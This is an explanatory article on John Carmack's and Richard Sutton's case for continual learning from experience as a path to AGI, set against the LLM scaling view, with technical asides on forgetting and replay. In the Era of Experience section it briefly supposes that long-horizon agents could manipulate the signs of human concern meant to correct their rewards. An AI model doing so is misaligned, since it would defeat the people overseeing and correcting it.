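# John Carmack on large language models and learning from experience as paths to AGI

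## Carmack's move into AI research and his first view of language models, 2019–2023

John Carmack, an American programmer who was the lead programmer of the video games Doom and Quake, has worked since 2019 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Most large companies pursuing AGI build on large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on very large amounts of text, and often images, to predict what comes next. People who hold the scaling view expect LLM-based systems to reach AGI with more computation, data and training. Carmack finds the achievements of LLMs awe-inspiring but has chosen a different approach. At Keen Technologies, which he founded in 2022, he tries to build agents that keep learning from experience, as animals do.

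Carmack came to AI research late, from engineering. *John Carmack’s New Holy Grail*, an early 2023 profile in Dallas Innovates, traces his three earlier careers in games at id Software, which he co-founded in 1991, in rockets at Armadillo Aerospace from 2000 to 2013, and in virtual reality at Oculus, which Facebook bought for $2 billion in 2014. In his *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025), Carmack takes some pride that id's game Quake drove demand for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which researchers now train neural networks.

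### From Oculus to Keen Technologies

Carmack gave up his full-time post as Oculus's chief technology officer on 13 November 2019 and became a part-time consultant there (Engadget, *John Carmack takes a step back at Oculus*, 2019). In his announcement, which UploadVR's *John Carmack Transitions To 'Consulting' Technical Role For Facebook's Oculus* reprints in full, he wrote that in games, rockets and virtual reality he had always had at least a vague "line of sight" to the solution, and that before he got too old he wanted to try a problem where he had none. He thought AGI was possible and enormously valuable, and that his own chance of making a difference was "non-negligible". He called this "a Pascal's Mugging sort of logic", after a thought experiment in which a tiny chance of a vast reward outweighs everything else. His second choice of project was cheap nuclear fission. He planned to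 work from home in the style of a Victorian gentleman scientist, with his son as assistant.

Carmack got the idea of moving into AI from OpenAI, whose founders tried to recruit him while he was still at Facebook (now Meta). According to the *UpperBound 25 talk notes*, he was flattered, because "I wasn't an AI guy". An early 2023 interview with Dallas Innovates, *John Carmack’s ‘Different Path’ to Artificial General Intelligence*, gives more detail. Sam Altman invited him to a conference, where he found Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever waiting to pitch him a job. Carmack did not take it, but he asked Sutskever for a reading list and worked through all of the roughly 40 research papers he received. He had already spent a week writing neural networks from scratch in C to be sure he understood the basics at the lowest level.

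For almost three years he paid for the work himself, and by his own account he drifted. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *John Carmack*, a five-hour conversation from 2022, he said he kept finding reasons not to rent GPUs in the cloud, so he bought a quarter-million-dollar machine that he would feel guilty about leaving idle. Dallas Innovates' *Legendary Dallas Innovator John Carmack Raises $20M for Artificial General Intelligence Startup* (2022) reported that Keen raised $20 million that August in a round led by the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Carmack said he could have provided the money himself, but that using other people's would make him more disciplined. He left Meta altogether that December. At that point Keen consisted of Carmack, one engineer, and Carmack's brother Peter as finance chief, and Carmack worked from an upstairs office at his house in Dallas.

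### Frozen weights and continual learning

An LLM is a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that startled programmers in 2020, has 175 billion of them. An LLM acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Developers gather a fixed collection of data, shuffle it and run it through the network in pieces. At each step, the network predicts the next fragment of text, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragment more likely.

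Further training follows, and today it often includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by acting, receiving rewards and adjusting its behaviour to get more reward. For an LLM, the "action" may be a complete solution to a mathematics problem or a working piece of software. A checker scores each attempt, and the training program makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. An LLM can therefore learn by trial and error, but it normally does so before release. The developers then freeze the model's weights, so nothing a user types changes them.

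*In-Cell Learning* (2026) gives a practical reason for freezing a model's weights. A released model collects benchmark reports, security reviews, integration tests and official sign-offs, all of which refer to one exact set of weights. If the weights change, those documents no longer describe the model in use.

A continual learner has no such cut-off, because its weights keep changing for as long as it is in use. Suppose that both kinds of system face a video game neither has seen before, in which blue objects restore health and red doors open only after two jumps. The continual learner may begin by pressing buttons almost at random. Each reward or lost life changes its weights slightly, and after enough play the skill is stored in the network itself, so the learner can still play even if every record of the session is erased.

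The LLM starts with an advantage because its training data contain a lot about games in general. It can also learn in context, which means it adapts to its current input without changing its weights. If the input includes a record of the last ten attempts, the model can infer the rule about blue objects and use it on the eleventh, which is much faster than adjusting weights by trial and error. However, because the weights haven't changed, the model retains nothing about the game in a new session without that record.

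The contrast is less sharp for LLM agents that save notes, because they can learn in a broad sense by writing down what they found out and reading it next time. *Learning on the Job* (2026) concerns agents that learn from feedback in this broad sense while their weights stay frozen. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares adaptation through context with adaptation through weight updates and recommends studying the two together. People dispute whether notes and context can substitute for changing the network's weights, particularly for skills that are hard to put into words, such as timing a jump.

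### What he said about the mainstream

Carmack took language models seriously from early on. *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, a July 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, reports that he felt "a slight shiver" at the discovery that GPT-3 could more or less write code. In March 2023 a young programmer asked him whether AI would make the profession pointless. Carmack advised concentrating on what a product does for people, since the code might be handwritten now and AI-guided later, as The Decoder reported in *John Carmack offers advice to developers worried about losing jobs to AI*.

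Carmack told Fridman that the papers behind the showpiece systems described models that were still feed-forward: "You push something in, something comes out on the end." None of them, he said, was "a being" going through a lifetime of learning. The feed-forward objection is weaker than it sounds for LLMs, because a model writing a long answer takes its own earlier words as input at every step and so carries information forward. But he was right about the lack of lifelong learning, since GPT-3 in 2022 kept nothing after a session ended.

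He made a related point about Gato, a DeepMind model from that year that could play Atari games and do many other tasks with one set of weights. Carmack said there was some "smoke and mirrors" in it, since Gato had not worked out how to play the games on its own. It learned from other RL agents that had already learned them, each using a reward function written by hand for that game.

This view rested on a general argument about loss functions. A loss function is a formula that measures how wrong a system's output is, and training adjusts the system to reduce that error. Carmack thought that wherever people could write such a formula, a specialised system would end up superhuman and cheaper than a general one, and that this would create trillions of dollars of value. He expected the approach to leave out tasks where success is too unclear to put into a formula, such as a strategy meeting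 with AI colleagues. He was unsure which tasks those would be. He himself raised the counter-argument that enough data solves almost everything, and he had a $10,000 bet that robotaxis would be an ordinary way to get around major cities by 2030.

The counter-argument has held up better. It seems that a model can learn vaguely defined tasks from a precisely defined training objective. Predicting the next fragment of text is a single, precise loss function, and a model trained on it picked up abilities for which nobody had written a formula. In 2020, GPT-3 was already producing web pages and guitar tabs.

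In the Dallas Innovates interview, Carmack said that companies that had raised billions were making a reasonable bet, because the road to AGI has plenty of "off-ramps", points where a firm can stop and revolutionise some business with what it already has. He worried that everyone would take the first one. Keen, he said, would have "zero near-term business opportunities". He had turned down an offer from Brendan Iribe, his former partner at Oculus, to build a company generating game content with AI, although he regarded it as an almost certain billion-dollar business.

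In the same interview he doubted that "the narrow machine-learning stuff" was a necessary step towards AGI. He meant mainstream commercial machine learning as a whole, including image generators and voice assistants, and he mentioned GPT-3 only to illustrate how many parameters a model can have and how little code it needs. But he said the tools of deep learning would almost certainly lead to AGI once somebody had worked out how to combine them.

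### A teachable creature

Carmack wanted to start by building something like a toddler. It could learn, and people could interact with it and teach it, though it would not be Einstein and could not do multiplication. He argued that the hard part would then be over, because many engineers and developmental psychologists could take up the work. Unlike schools, they could restore the pupil to last week's state, or try two curricula on identical copies and keep the better one.

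He pictured this creature watching Sesame Street and playing old console games in a virtual room, running at about 30 frames a second so that a human teacher could praise or scold it in real time. He thought it needed no body, since his years working on rockets had taught him that physical machinery breaks and slows everything down. He told Fridman he would almost dismiss anyone who made embodiment central to the search for AGI. By 2025 Keen had a robot moving the joystick of an Atari console, but its purpose was to test learning in real time, and it did not mark a turn to humanoids.

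Carmack guessed that AGI still needed fewer than six key insights, each of which would fit on the back of an envelope, and that the finished program would be some tens of thousands of lines that one person could write. His evidence was the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information, with perhaps 40 megabytes of it for the brain. That is a fair reason to think that the recipe for a learning machine can be short. It doesn't show how hard the recipe is to find, and evolution took a long time to produce the brain. It also doesn't favour his approach over the mainstream one, since by his own estimate the core code of GPT-3 is only thousands of lines long.

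Carmack expected to find some of the missing ideas in old papers. He thought researchers in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s had tried things that failed only because they ran them on one-megahertz computers. He therefore planned to spend several years on small experiments before buying computing power. He told Dallas Innovates that he wanted to "figure out these six important things" before wasting $100 million of someone's money on a warehouse of GPUs. The leading laboratories were instead scaling up a method they already had to see what it would do.

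Carmack put the chance that someone, somewhere, would achieve initial success by 2030 at 60%. He defined success as a being running on computers that most people would recognise as intelligent, conscious and more or less on a human level, whether or not it had yet affected the economy. A toddler that cannot multiply would not meet that definition, so people could disagree about what would count.

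### Why he stayed out of the crowd

Much of what Carmack said in these years was about where one more researcher could be useful, and would hold even if LLMs led to AGI. He complained of "groupthink", saying that OpenAI, then Google, then Facebook released image generators within months of each other because they drew on the same pool of academics who had read the same papers. Machine-learning researchers often start a search from several random points in case one leads to a dead end, and he offered himself as one of those points. He added that the rest of the industry was heading somewhere fabulous and doing a great job of it. He also had enough money to risk failing. The *UpperBound 25 talk notes* similarly explain that he stayed out of LLM work because plenty of people were already advancing it.

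His odds fit this reading. He gave himself perhaps "a couple percent chance" of reaching AGI, and said it would be hubristic to expect to beat everyone at OpenAI, DeepMind and the Chinese laboratories. Since he put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 60%, nearly all of his confidence rested on other people, many of whom were building language models.

Carmack made fewer claims about what the language models of 2022 lacked, and experiments could test them. He said the models did not keep learning over a lifetime, had no long-term memory of their own, and had no goals. He did not argue in either interview that an LLM could never acquire these things.

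When Sutton joined him in September 2023, Carmack still described a field rich in money, computing power and data but "dominated by fashions that may yet hinder important breakthroughs", in the words of Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023). The two men aimed to build a "genuine AI prototype" by 2030. They would concentrate on learning and leave products for later, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Tech pioneers partner to create artificial general intelligence by 2030* (2023), although Carmack told the launch audience that the work could make him a trillionaire if everything went well.

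## Richard Sutton's Bitter Lesson and the partnership with Carmack, 2019–2025

Richard Sutton had spent decades on reinforcement learning before he joined Carmack in 2023. He invented some of its main techniques, co-wrote its standard textbook and later won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Many AI researchers know him best for a short essay, "The Bitter Lesson", which both enthusiasts and critics of LLMs cite to support their views.

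### The argument of the essay

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. Sutton attributes this to the steadily falling price of computation. A researcher has a roughly fixed amount of computation during a single project, so the obvious way to improve a system is to build in what people know about the problem. This helps for a while, but once computers get much faster, a simpler method run on a larger scale outperforms the hand-built system.

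In chess, most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. The researchers who had favored human knowledge complained that people didn't play this way. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In addition to searching, Go programs played against themselves to learn a value function, which estimates how well a position is likely to turn out.

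The same happened in speech recognition. In a competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning later did better with even less built-in knowledge. Early computer vision programs looked for edges and cylinders. The neural networks that replaced them have only a few built-in assumptions, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image.

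Sutton thought that two methods scale without apparent limit: search, which tries many possibilities, and learning, which adjusts a system using data. He argued that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop writing them in by hand and build only the methods for finding them. He wanted agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

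### Two readings

Many people who build LLMs regard them as the best confirmation of the bitter lesson. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, a reply to Sutton, the AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy (2025) writes that Sutton's essay has become almost a biblical text at the leading laboratories, where researchers ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it improves with more computation alone.

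Their main evidence is a regularity called a scaling law. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of model four times, each time with ten times as much computation as the last, and with more data and a larger network to match. The error in predicting text might be 3.00, 2.70, 2.43 and 2.19. These numbers are invented, but each tenfold increase typically removes about the same fraction of the error, without anyone adding rules of grammar or a list of facts. The developer can then forecast an error of roughly 1.97 for the next run before paying for it.

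A curve of this kind forecasts prediction error but doesn't show what level of error would amount to AGI, so anyone who expects scaling to lead there is also judging what a model with lower error will be able to do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes that judgement in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), where he expects LLMs to reach AGI first. His version of the scaling view is moderate, since he also thinks LLMs will need a much better way of learning from their surroundings.

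Patel had put the LLM builders' reading to Sutton in September 2025, in the interview *Richard Sutton*. Sutton granted that LLMs use massive computation and keep improving with it "up to the limits of the Internet", but said they also put in lots of human knowledge. He expected systems that gather their own data to overtake LLMs, which would make LLMs another example of the lesson, like the hand-built chess programs.

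The essay gives some support to both sides. Sutton credited deep learning's success in speech partly to "learning on huge training sets", and people had supplied that data too. An LLM trained on internet text looks rather similar. But a model trained on human writing surely contains what people have discovered. Sutton's own reading had become firmer by the time of *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022), which listed human-labelled training sets among the methods that do not scale with computing power. In any case, the lesson is a historical generalisation, and Sutton told Patel that it need not hold for the next 70 years.

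### The Alberta Plan

In the plan, Sutton and his two Alberta colleagues describe an RL agent that receives only observations and a single number, the reward, from its environment. The agent has no special training set and no access to the world's internal workings.

The Alberta Plan also requires "temporal uniformity", which means that the same algorithms run at every moment of the agent's life. If the agent learns at all, it learns on every time step. LLMs usually break this rule, because they go through a long training phase and then their weights are frozen.

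The agent has four parts. Perception condenses everything that has happened so far into a summary of the current situation, and a policy chooses an action. A value function predicts future reward. A transition model predicts the result of each action, and the agent uses it to plan in the background while the policy keeps reacting.

The value function lets an agent learn from a distant goal through temporal difference learning, a technique of Sutton's. He gave Patel the example of a chess player who rates the chance of winning at 50%, takes a piece, and then rates it at 60%. The increase serves as an immediate reward for the capture, although the game is far from over. Patel asked whether this could work for someone building a start-up over ten years, and Sutton thought it could, because each sign of progress raises the estimated chance of success. Karpathy did not find this compelling and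 suspects that people do something other than RL over such long periods.

The plan has twelve steps and begins with a very small problem: predicting a number from a fixed set of inputs when the right answer keeps drifting. The agent adjusts the weight $w_i$ on each input $i$ by the rule

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha_i\,(y^* - y)\,\tilde{x}_i$$

where $y^*$ is the correct answer, $y$ is the prediction, $\tilde{x}_i$ is the input after rescaling, and $\alpha_i$ is the step size, which controls how far the weight moves. Conventional methods often use one step size for all the weights, and an expert picks it. Sutton and colleagues want a separate one for every weight, set by a further learning process. If the task is to predict how late a bus will be, the step size for rainfall should stay large and the one for the colour of the driver's jacket should shrink towards zero. The agent then learns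 which inputs are worth learning about.

Later steps add the invention of new features, then control, then planning. In the eleventh, an architecture called Oak, the agent creates subtasks from the features it has found most useful, learns a skill for each, and drops the ones that never help it plan. The twelfth uses such an agent to amplify the intelligence of a person or another agent.

The Alberta Plan was a research programme with large gaps, which it acknowledged. It called perception perhaps the least understood part of the agent and said that nobody yet knew how to plan well in general. It predicted that its first complete prototype would be weak and perhaps not very impressive. Someone who judged methods by their present performance would therefore have had little reason in 2022 to prefer this one to LLMs. The case for it rested on what it might do with far more computation.

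### The partnership with Keen

Carmack and Sutton announced their partnership at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) in September 2023. According to Amii, Carmack said then that they both stood "somewhat outside the mainstream", with agency and time as their central themes. Agency here means choosing actions to reach goals. The emphasis on time suits an agent that learns from one continuous sequence of events, like the one in the Alberta Plan. Carmack also said Sutton's work had been formative in his AI education.

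Sutton kept his university post in Edmonton. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected Keen's staff to spend some time on research with Sutton's colleagues. In his AI newsletter, *Import AI 342*, Clark (2023) saw the deal as a sign of how attitudes had changed, since people had derided the idea of AGI a few years earlier and some of the world's most accomplished people were now making their own bets on it.

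Taproot Edmonton reported that Sutton called it "truly audacious" for a small team to compete with companies that had thousands of technical staff, then softened the claim to making "a contribution". Carmack was bolder, saying that although nobody had "line of sight" on a solution, a phrase he had used in 2019 when he gave up his full-time post at Oculus, there was "not that much left to do". TechSpot reported that he guessed something really big would be publicly visible in six to eight years and expected future textbooks on building AGI to have a chapter on Keen. Sutton's target for 2030 was a prototype that shows "signs of life", well short of AGI.

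Carmack and Sutton shared themes, but not all of Sutton's conclusions can be attributed to Carmack. At the launch, Carmack complained about fashions in the field but did not say that LLMs have no goals or that imitating people is the wrong place to start. Sutton made those claims two years later. In 2025, Carmack presented his own, separate argument against relying on pretraining.

### The Era of Experience

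In April 2025 Sutton and David Silver, who had led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) that AI agents should learn from data they produce by acting instead of from human data. They thought imitation could make a system competent at many things but probably not superhuman in the most important ones, because new theorems and scientific breakthroughs go beyond what people have written down. They also thought that developers had used up most of the best human data, or soon would.

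Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language. It began with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton want an agent to have a single stream of experience lasting months or years, unlike a chatbot, which has short episodes and carries little from one to the next. A health assistant could follow a user's sleep and exercise over many months and change its advice when the advice fails. Before recommending a gym or a podcast, it would use a learned model of the world to predict how each would affect the user's heart rate and sleep. It would then correct the model using the actual readings.

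The system's rewards would be "grounded", meaning that they measure what an action led to. If an expert grades a cake recipe just by reading it, the system can only learn to satisfy that expert, and it will miss good recipes that experts underrate. If someone bakes the cake, eats it and reports that it was tasty, the reward is grounded, even though it came from a person. Since no single signal would make a good general assistant, Silver and Sutton suggest a second neural network that turns a user's request into a reward. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the mixture based on the user's later satisfaction.

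Silver and Sutton accept that such agents bring new dangers. People have fewer chances to step in when an agent pursues long-term goals on its own, and its thinking may be harder to interpret once it no longer resembles human thought. They hope that the agent would notice human distress and change its behaviour, and that signs of concern would prompt a correction to a bad reward before it did serious damage. Both hopes assume that the agent reads those signs correctly, but it might also learn to manipulate them. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that there is no guarantee of perfect alignment.

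The paper is more favorable to LLMs than one might expect. It cites AlphaProof, which first learned from human proofs. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton define learning by trial and error broadly enough to include adaptation in context as well as changes to the weights. By that definition, an LLM agent that reads the record of its failed attempts and does better on the next one is already learning from experience.

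### Sutton's case against LLMs

Sutton was more critical of LLMs in an interview with Patel that September. The headline's description of LLMs as a dead end is Patel's summary of Sutton's view. In the interview, Sutton said that LLMs start "in the wrong place".

Sutton first argued that predicting the next piece of text is not a goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world. He follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel answered that LLMs had just reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad after RL, so they must have had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton agreed that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics resembles planning, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. This concession limits his objection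 to models that have had no RL. Programming also does not fit neatly into his distinction between mathematics and the physical world, because an agent runs its code and sees what happens. Silver and Sutton had listed this kind of feedback as a step towards the era of experience.

Sutton also said that LLMs have no ground truth. He argued that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that an unexpected event does not change them. Patel pointed out that a model can sensibly predict a user's likely reply when asked. Sutton considered this only an answer to a question, since the model will not adjust when the prediction fails. He is right that a released model's weights do not change in response. But his claim that LLMs cannot predict what will happen seems too strong, because a great deal of text records the results of people's actions, and a model has to capture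 some of those regularities to predict the text.

Sutton's best argument is that an agent must learn on the job because the world is too big for anyone to teach it everything in advance. A new employee becomes useful by picking up the habits of particular clients and colleagues, which no training set contains. Patel agreed that AI would need to learn this way whether or not it started from LLMs.

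One of Sutton's criticisms also applies to the approach he favours, learning from experience, when the agent uses the same kind of neural network. He said that nothing in gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights, makes the network generalise well, and that training on something new often damages what it knew before (catastrophic forgetting). When Patel asked whether RL had shown the transfer between tasks that a general agent would need, Sutton replied, "We're not seeing transfer anywhere."

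Sutton and Patel disagreed largely about which kind of intelligence to explain. Sutton said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding people, with language as a thin layer on top. Patel wanted to explain what lets people make semiconductors. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who has argued that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted the example but thought such copying was a small addition to trial and error.

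### Patel's reply: imitation as a starting point

Patel asked why one could not start with an LLM and then let it learn from experience. Sutton said that nothing rules this out in principle, but that it had always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that this was because people get locked into the approach based on human knowledge.

In his Dwarkesh Podcast reflections a few days later, Patel compared pretraining data to fossil fuels, an analogy he took from Ilya Sutskever. Fossil fuels will run out, he said, but no civilisation could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. He also brought up AlphaGo, which learned from human games before it played against itself, and AlphaZero, which learned from scratch. Both were superhuman, though AlphaZero was better and used much more computation.

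There is a good technical reason to think Patel is right about the starting point. RL strengthens successful attempts, so it needs some successes first. A program that picks characters at random from a set of 50 would produce a particular 20-character answer about once in 10<sup>34</sup> tries, so in practice it would never receive a reward. A pretrained model that gets one attempt in a hundred right gives RL plenty of successes to strengthen. Patel noted that nobody knew how to get the Olympiad results without a pretrained model.

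Patel was less convincing when he called imitation a form of RL with episodes one token long (a token is a fragment of text), though his argument doesn't need this claim. In RL, an agent's action affects what it sees next, whereas in pretraining the next token is the same whatever the model guessed, which is what Sutton had objected to.

Continuing to learn after pretraining is the harder problem. Patel estimated that an LLM trained on a final pass or fail gets about one bit of information from an episode that may run to tens of thousands of tokens, while an animal learns from everything it observes. Researchers had told him that the simplest way to keep training a model on everything it sees does not work very well. He suggested letting the model decide when to train itself, but was agnostic about whether that would succeed. He had therefore shown that pretraining is useful for RL, but only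 guessed that it leads to continual learning. He and Sutton differ mainly about what comes first, since Patel expected that if LLMs reach AGI first, the systems they build will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision.

### Karpathy's reply: pretraining as evolution

Karpathy conceded more to Sutton than Patel did. He agreed that animals do not learn by having the correct action forced on them, and that today's LLMs involve people at every stage, from those who write the training text to the engineers who tune the mix of RL tasks. But he doubted that anyone could build a system that learns everything from experience alone. AlphaZero learned Go that way, but he considers Go a small, closed environment, essentially a harder version of tic-tac-toe.

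Karpathy argued that animals do not learn from scratch. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within a few dozen minutes, and it could never learn to do so by twitching its muscles at random until something worked. Evolution has already set up its brain. AI developers cannot rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on vast numbers of internet documents, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". He wrote that the resulting models are more like ghosts than animals because they are imperfect replicas distilled from human documents. He thought developers might gradually make them more animal-like, or that they might stay as different from animals as planes are from birds, and he put his uncertainty in double-digit percentages.

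The zebra example is good evidence against starting from a blank slate, but weaker evidence for starting from text. Carmack allowed about 40 megabytes of the human genome for the brain, which leaves little room for facts. Evolution seems to have supplied instincts and a brain that keeps learning for life. Pretraining supplies an enormous stock of facts, and developers then freeze the resulting model. In an interview with Patel that October, which Willison quotes on his weblog, Karpathy himself listed continual learning among the things LLM agents lacked and guessed that it would take about a decade to work through the whole list.

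Sutton has a different way to avoid starting from nothing each time. He told Patel that one digital agent could learn about the world from experience and that developers could then copy it as the starting point for the next. He thought this would matter much more than learning from people. Only the first agent would have to learn from nothing, without human text, but neither Sutton nor anyone else had shown how to do that outside games and other narrow settings. His view of LLMs has since become milder, or at least more exact. Sutton, who has now co-founded the company Oak Lab, says that they represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

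## Carmack's 2025 argument for learning from a stream of experience

Carmack presented his technical case in May 2025 at Upper Bound, Amii's annual AI conference in Edmonton. In the *UpperBound 25 talk notes*, he says he believes in learning from "a stream of interactive experience", as people and animals do. He contrasts this with the "throw-everything-in-a-blender approach" of pretraining an LLM on shuffled data. He says an LLM can "know everything without learning anything". He seems to mean that the model holds a vast number of facts but never had to find anything out by acting, then remember it and build on it.

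### What he concedes to LLMs

Carmack says the blender can still be "world-changingly valuable", although he left it to the many people already working on it.

A month earlier, he had publicly defended AI tools in reply to a critic of Microsoft's AI-generated demo of Quake II, a game from Carmack's own company. Willison quotes much of the reply in *4 posts tagged “john-carmack”*. Carmack recalled assembling the machine code for his first games by hand, work that later software had made as irrelevant as "chariot wheel maintenance". He expected AI to help the best developers do better and small teams do more. He thought people would eventually get a whole game from a prompt, but that dedicated teams would still make better ones. He didn't know whether the number of jobs would shrink, as it did in farming, or grow, as it did for people who make a living on social media. But he considered refusing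 power tools a losing strategy. Techdirt's *Calm Down About Video Game AI Tech Demos, Folks* reports that he called building them "central to all the progress in computers".

That November, D Magazine published an interview with him under the headline *John Carmack Predicts AI Won't Change the World as Much as People Think*. This is consistent with his calling LLMs world-changing, because the headline is about his forecast relative to other people's, which were very high in 2025.

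Carmack also acknowledges that the Bitter Lesson could count against his own approach. He is "at least a little wary" that transformers, the type of network behind most LLMs, might take over the work of traditional RL. He asks whether an LLM could learn to do well in an environment that wasn't in its training data if someone told it to learn carefully. If so, he says, that would be an important Bitter Lesson, "even if grotesquely inefficient". This concession means he can't defend his approach just by showing that LLMs learn inefficiently.

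By September 2026 the answer to his question was largely yes. In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, an agent explores unfamiliar environments and has to infer the goal without written instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The gap suggests that this kind of learning depends heavily on keeping a record in context. However, Carmack's talk was mostly about acting in environments that don't wait for the agent to move and keeping a skill in the weights through days of other work, and the benchmark required neither of Astra.

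### Why he settled on Atari

Carmack first planned an endless "video wall" of television programmes and games that an agent would explore as its curiosity led it. He thought an agent would understand games faster if it had already learned from television that objects persist when out of sight. He dropped the video because playing several games already raised enough fundamental problems. He had also chosen the Sega Master System, partly to be contrarian, but gave it up because so much published research used Atari games.

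Carmack likes commercial games because no researcher designed them. He says people who build an environment to test their own idea will inevitably make it easier for the idea to look good. He avoids Minecraft and Pokémon because they are so complex that researchers are tempted to read the game's internal data instead of the pixels a player sees.

DeepMind showed in 2013 that a network could learn seven Atari games from pixels, and by 2015 it had extended this to dozens. Researchers usually give an agent 200 million frames of experience, about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Carmack finds this unimpressive compared with a graduate student who learns a game in an hour, but rather impressive for something like a newborn baby opening its eyes. With hundreds of millions of frames, agents now match or beat the best reported human scores on most of the games. Carmack has little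 interest in raising those scores further and wants to know how agents cope with conditions closer to those of an animal's life.

### Acting while the world moves on

In most RL research the game stops after every frame until the agent has chosen an action. Carmack objects that "reality is not a turn based game". He reverses the usual software design so that the environment calls the agent and keeps running whether or not the agent is ready.

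This makes speed important. Classic algorithms can make about 15 decisions a second on consumer hardware, with each action held for four frames. Some of the newer algorithms, which learn from much less play, are orders of magnitude too slow.

Delay is a separate problem. Carmack notes that people average more than 160 milliseconds on web-based reaction tests, and in that time an Atari game advances almost ten frames. An agent with a similar delay presses left and then sees the result of whatever it pressed ten frames ago. Simple algorithms that only learn which actions lead to reward tolerate this fairly well, though their play gets worse, quickly in Breakout and more slowly in Ms. Pac-Man. Many of the best modern agents fail badly because they predict what each action will do using models in which actions take effect at once, as moves do in a board game.

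A programmer could restore much of the lost performance by telling the agent exactly how long the delay is. Carmack thinks this avoids the problem, because a general agent should learn for itself to match its actions to their effects. Keen built its Atari-playing robot partly to find out what else differs between simulation and reality.

He also wants agents to learn from one copy of a game at a time. Many researchers run dozens of copies at once, which gives the network a varied sample for every update, but an animal has only one life to learn from. Carmack says that if an algorithm fails when it has only a single stream of experience, something is wrong with it relative to biological intelligence.

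### Learning tasks in sequence

According to Carmack, if one of today's agents gets good at a game and then spends millions of steps on others, it plays almost randomly when it returns to the first. A person would recover most of the old skill quickly, even after years. The agent relearns the game faster than it learned it the first time, so its network has retained something, but Carmack calls the result "unacceptable".

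The cause is that every change to a neural network's weights affects its output for every input. A simplified network shows why. Suppose it estimates the value of a screen $s$ as a weighted sum of features, $V(s)=\sum_i w_i x_i(s)$. After a surprise of size $\delta$ on a different screen $s'$, training changes each weight by $\alpha\,\delta\,x_i(s')$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. The estimate for the old screen then moves too, by

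$$\Delta V(s) = \alpha\,\delta \sum_i x_i(s)\,x_i(s')$$

The sum is normally zero only if the two screens have no features in common, and in practice screens from different games share many. Even if these side effects were random, they would not fully cancel out. Random steps add up in proportion to the square root of their number, so a billion of them would move the estimate about 30,000 times as far as one. Carmack makes the same point when he says that even random walks become destructive after billions of steps.

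Carmack considers it cheating to tell the agent which game it is playing, because he sees no real difference between entering a new game and reaching a new level. For the same reason, he rules out restarting the schedule for exploration or learning rates whenever the game changes.

LLM developers avoid most of this forgetting by shuffling the training data. Each update in pretraining uses an enormous batch of text on many subjects, so no subject is absent for long. Carmack proposes that these huge batches are necessary, not just a convenient way to use many GPUs. In his view, an LLM trained on a library in order, one passage at a time, would forget each book as it trained on the next. If he is right, shuffling works because it removes the order of events, and an agent that learns during its life cannot shuffle in experiences it has not had yet.

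Carmack thinks, however, that an agent could keep a perfect record of everything it has seen, since storing terabytes is affordable, and rehearse old games from it in shuffled order. He disagrees on this with Sutton and their Keen colleague Joseph Modayil, who like the ideal of "streaming RL", in which an agent learns from each moment as it comes and stores none of it for replay. Carmack doubts that such an agent could learn diverse tasks over days of training. The developers of an LLM could also store records of its recent work and add them to the next training run, so his argument is compatible with a hybrid of the two approaches.

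### Untested fantasy

Replaying stored experience has its own danger. Many RL algorithms estimate the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ by moving it towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward received, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below one that discounts later rewards. The second term is the network's own guess about the best next action. Suppose the stored games come from a driver who never took a certain side road, and the network wrongly guesses that the road is worth a great deal. Training from storage will then raise the value of every turn leading towards it. An agent still playing the game would try the road, crash and correct the estimate. One that learns only from the record never finds out, and in Carmack's phrase it can drift into "a coherent fantasy untested by reality".

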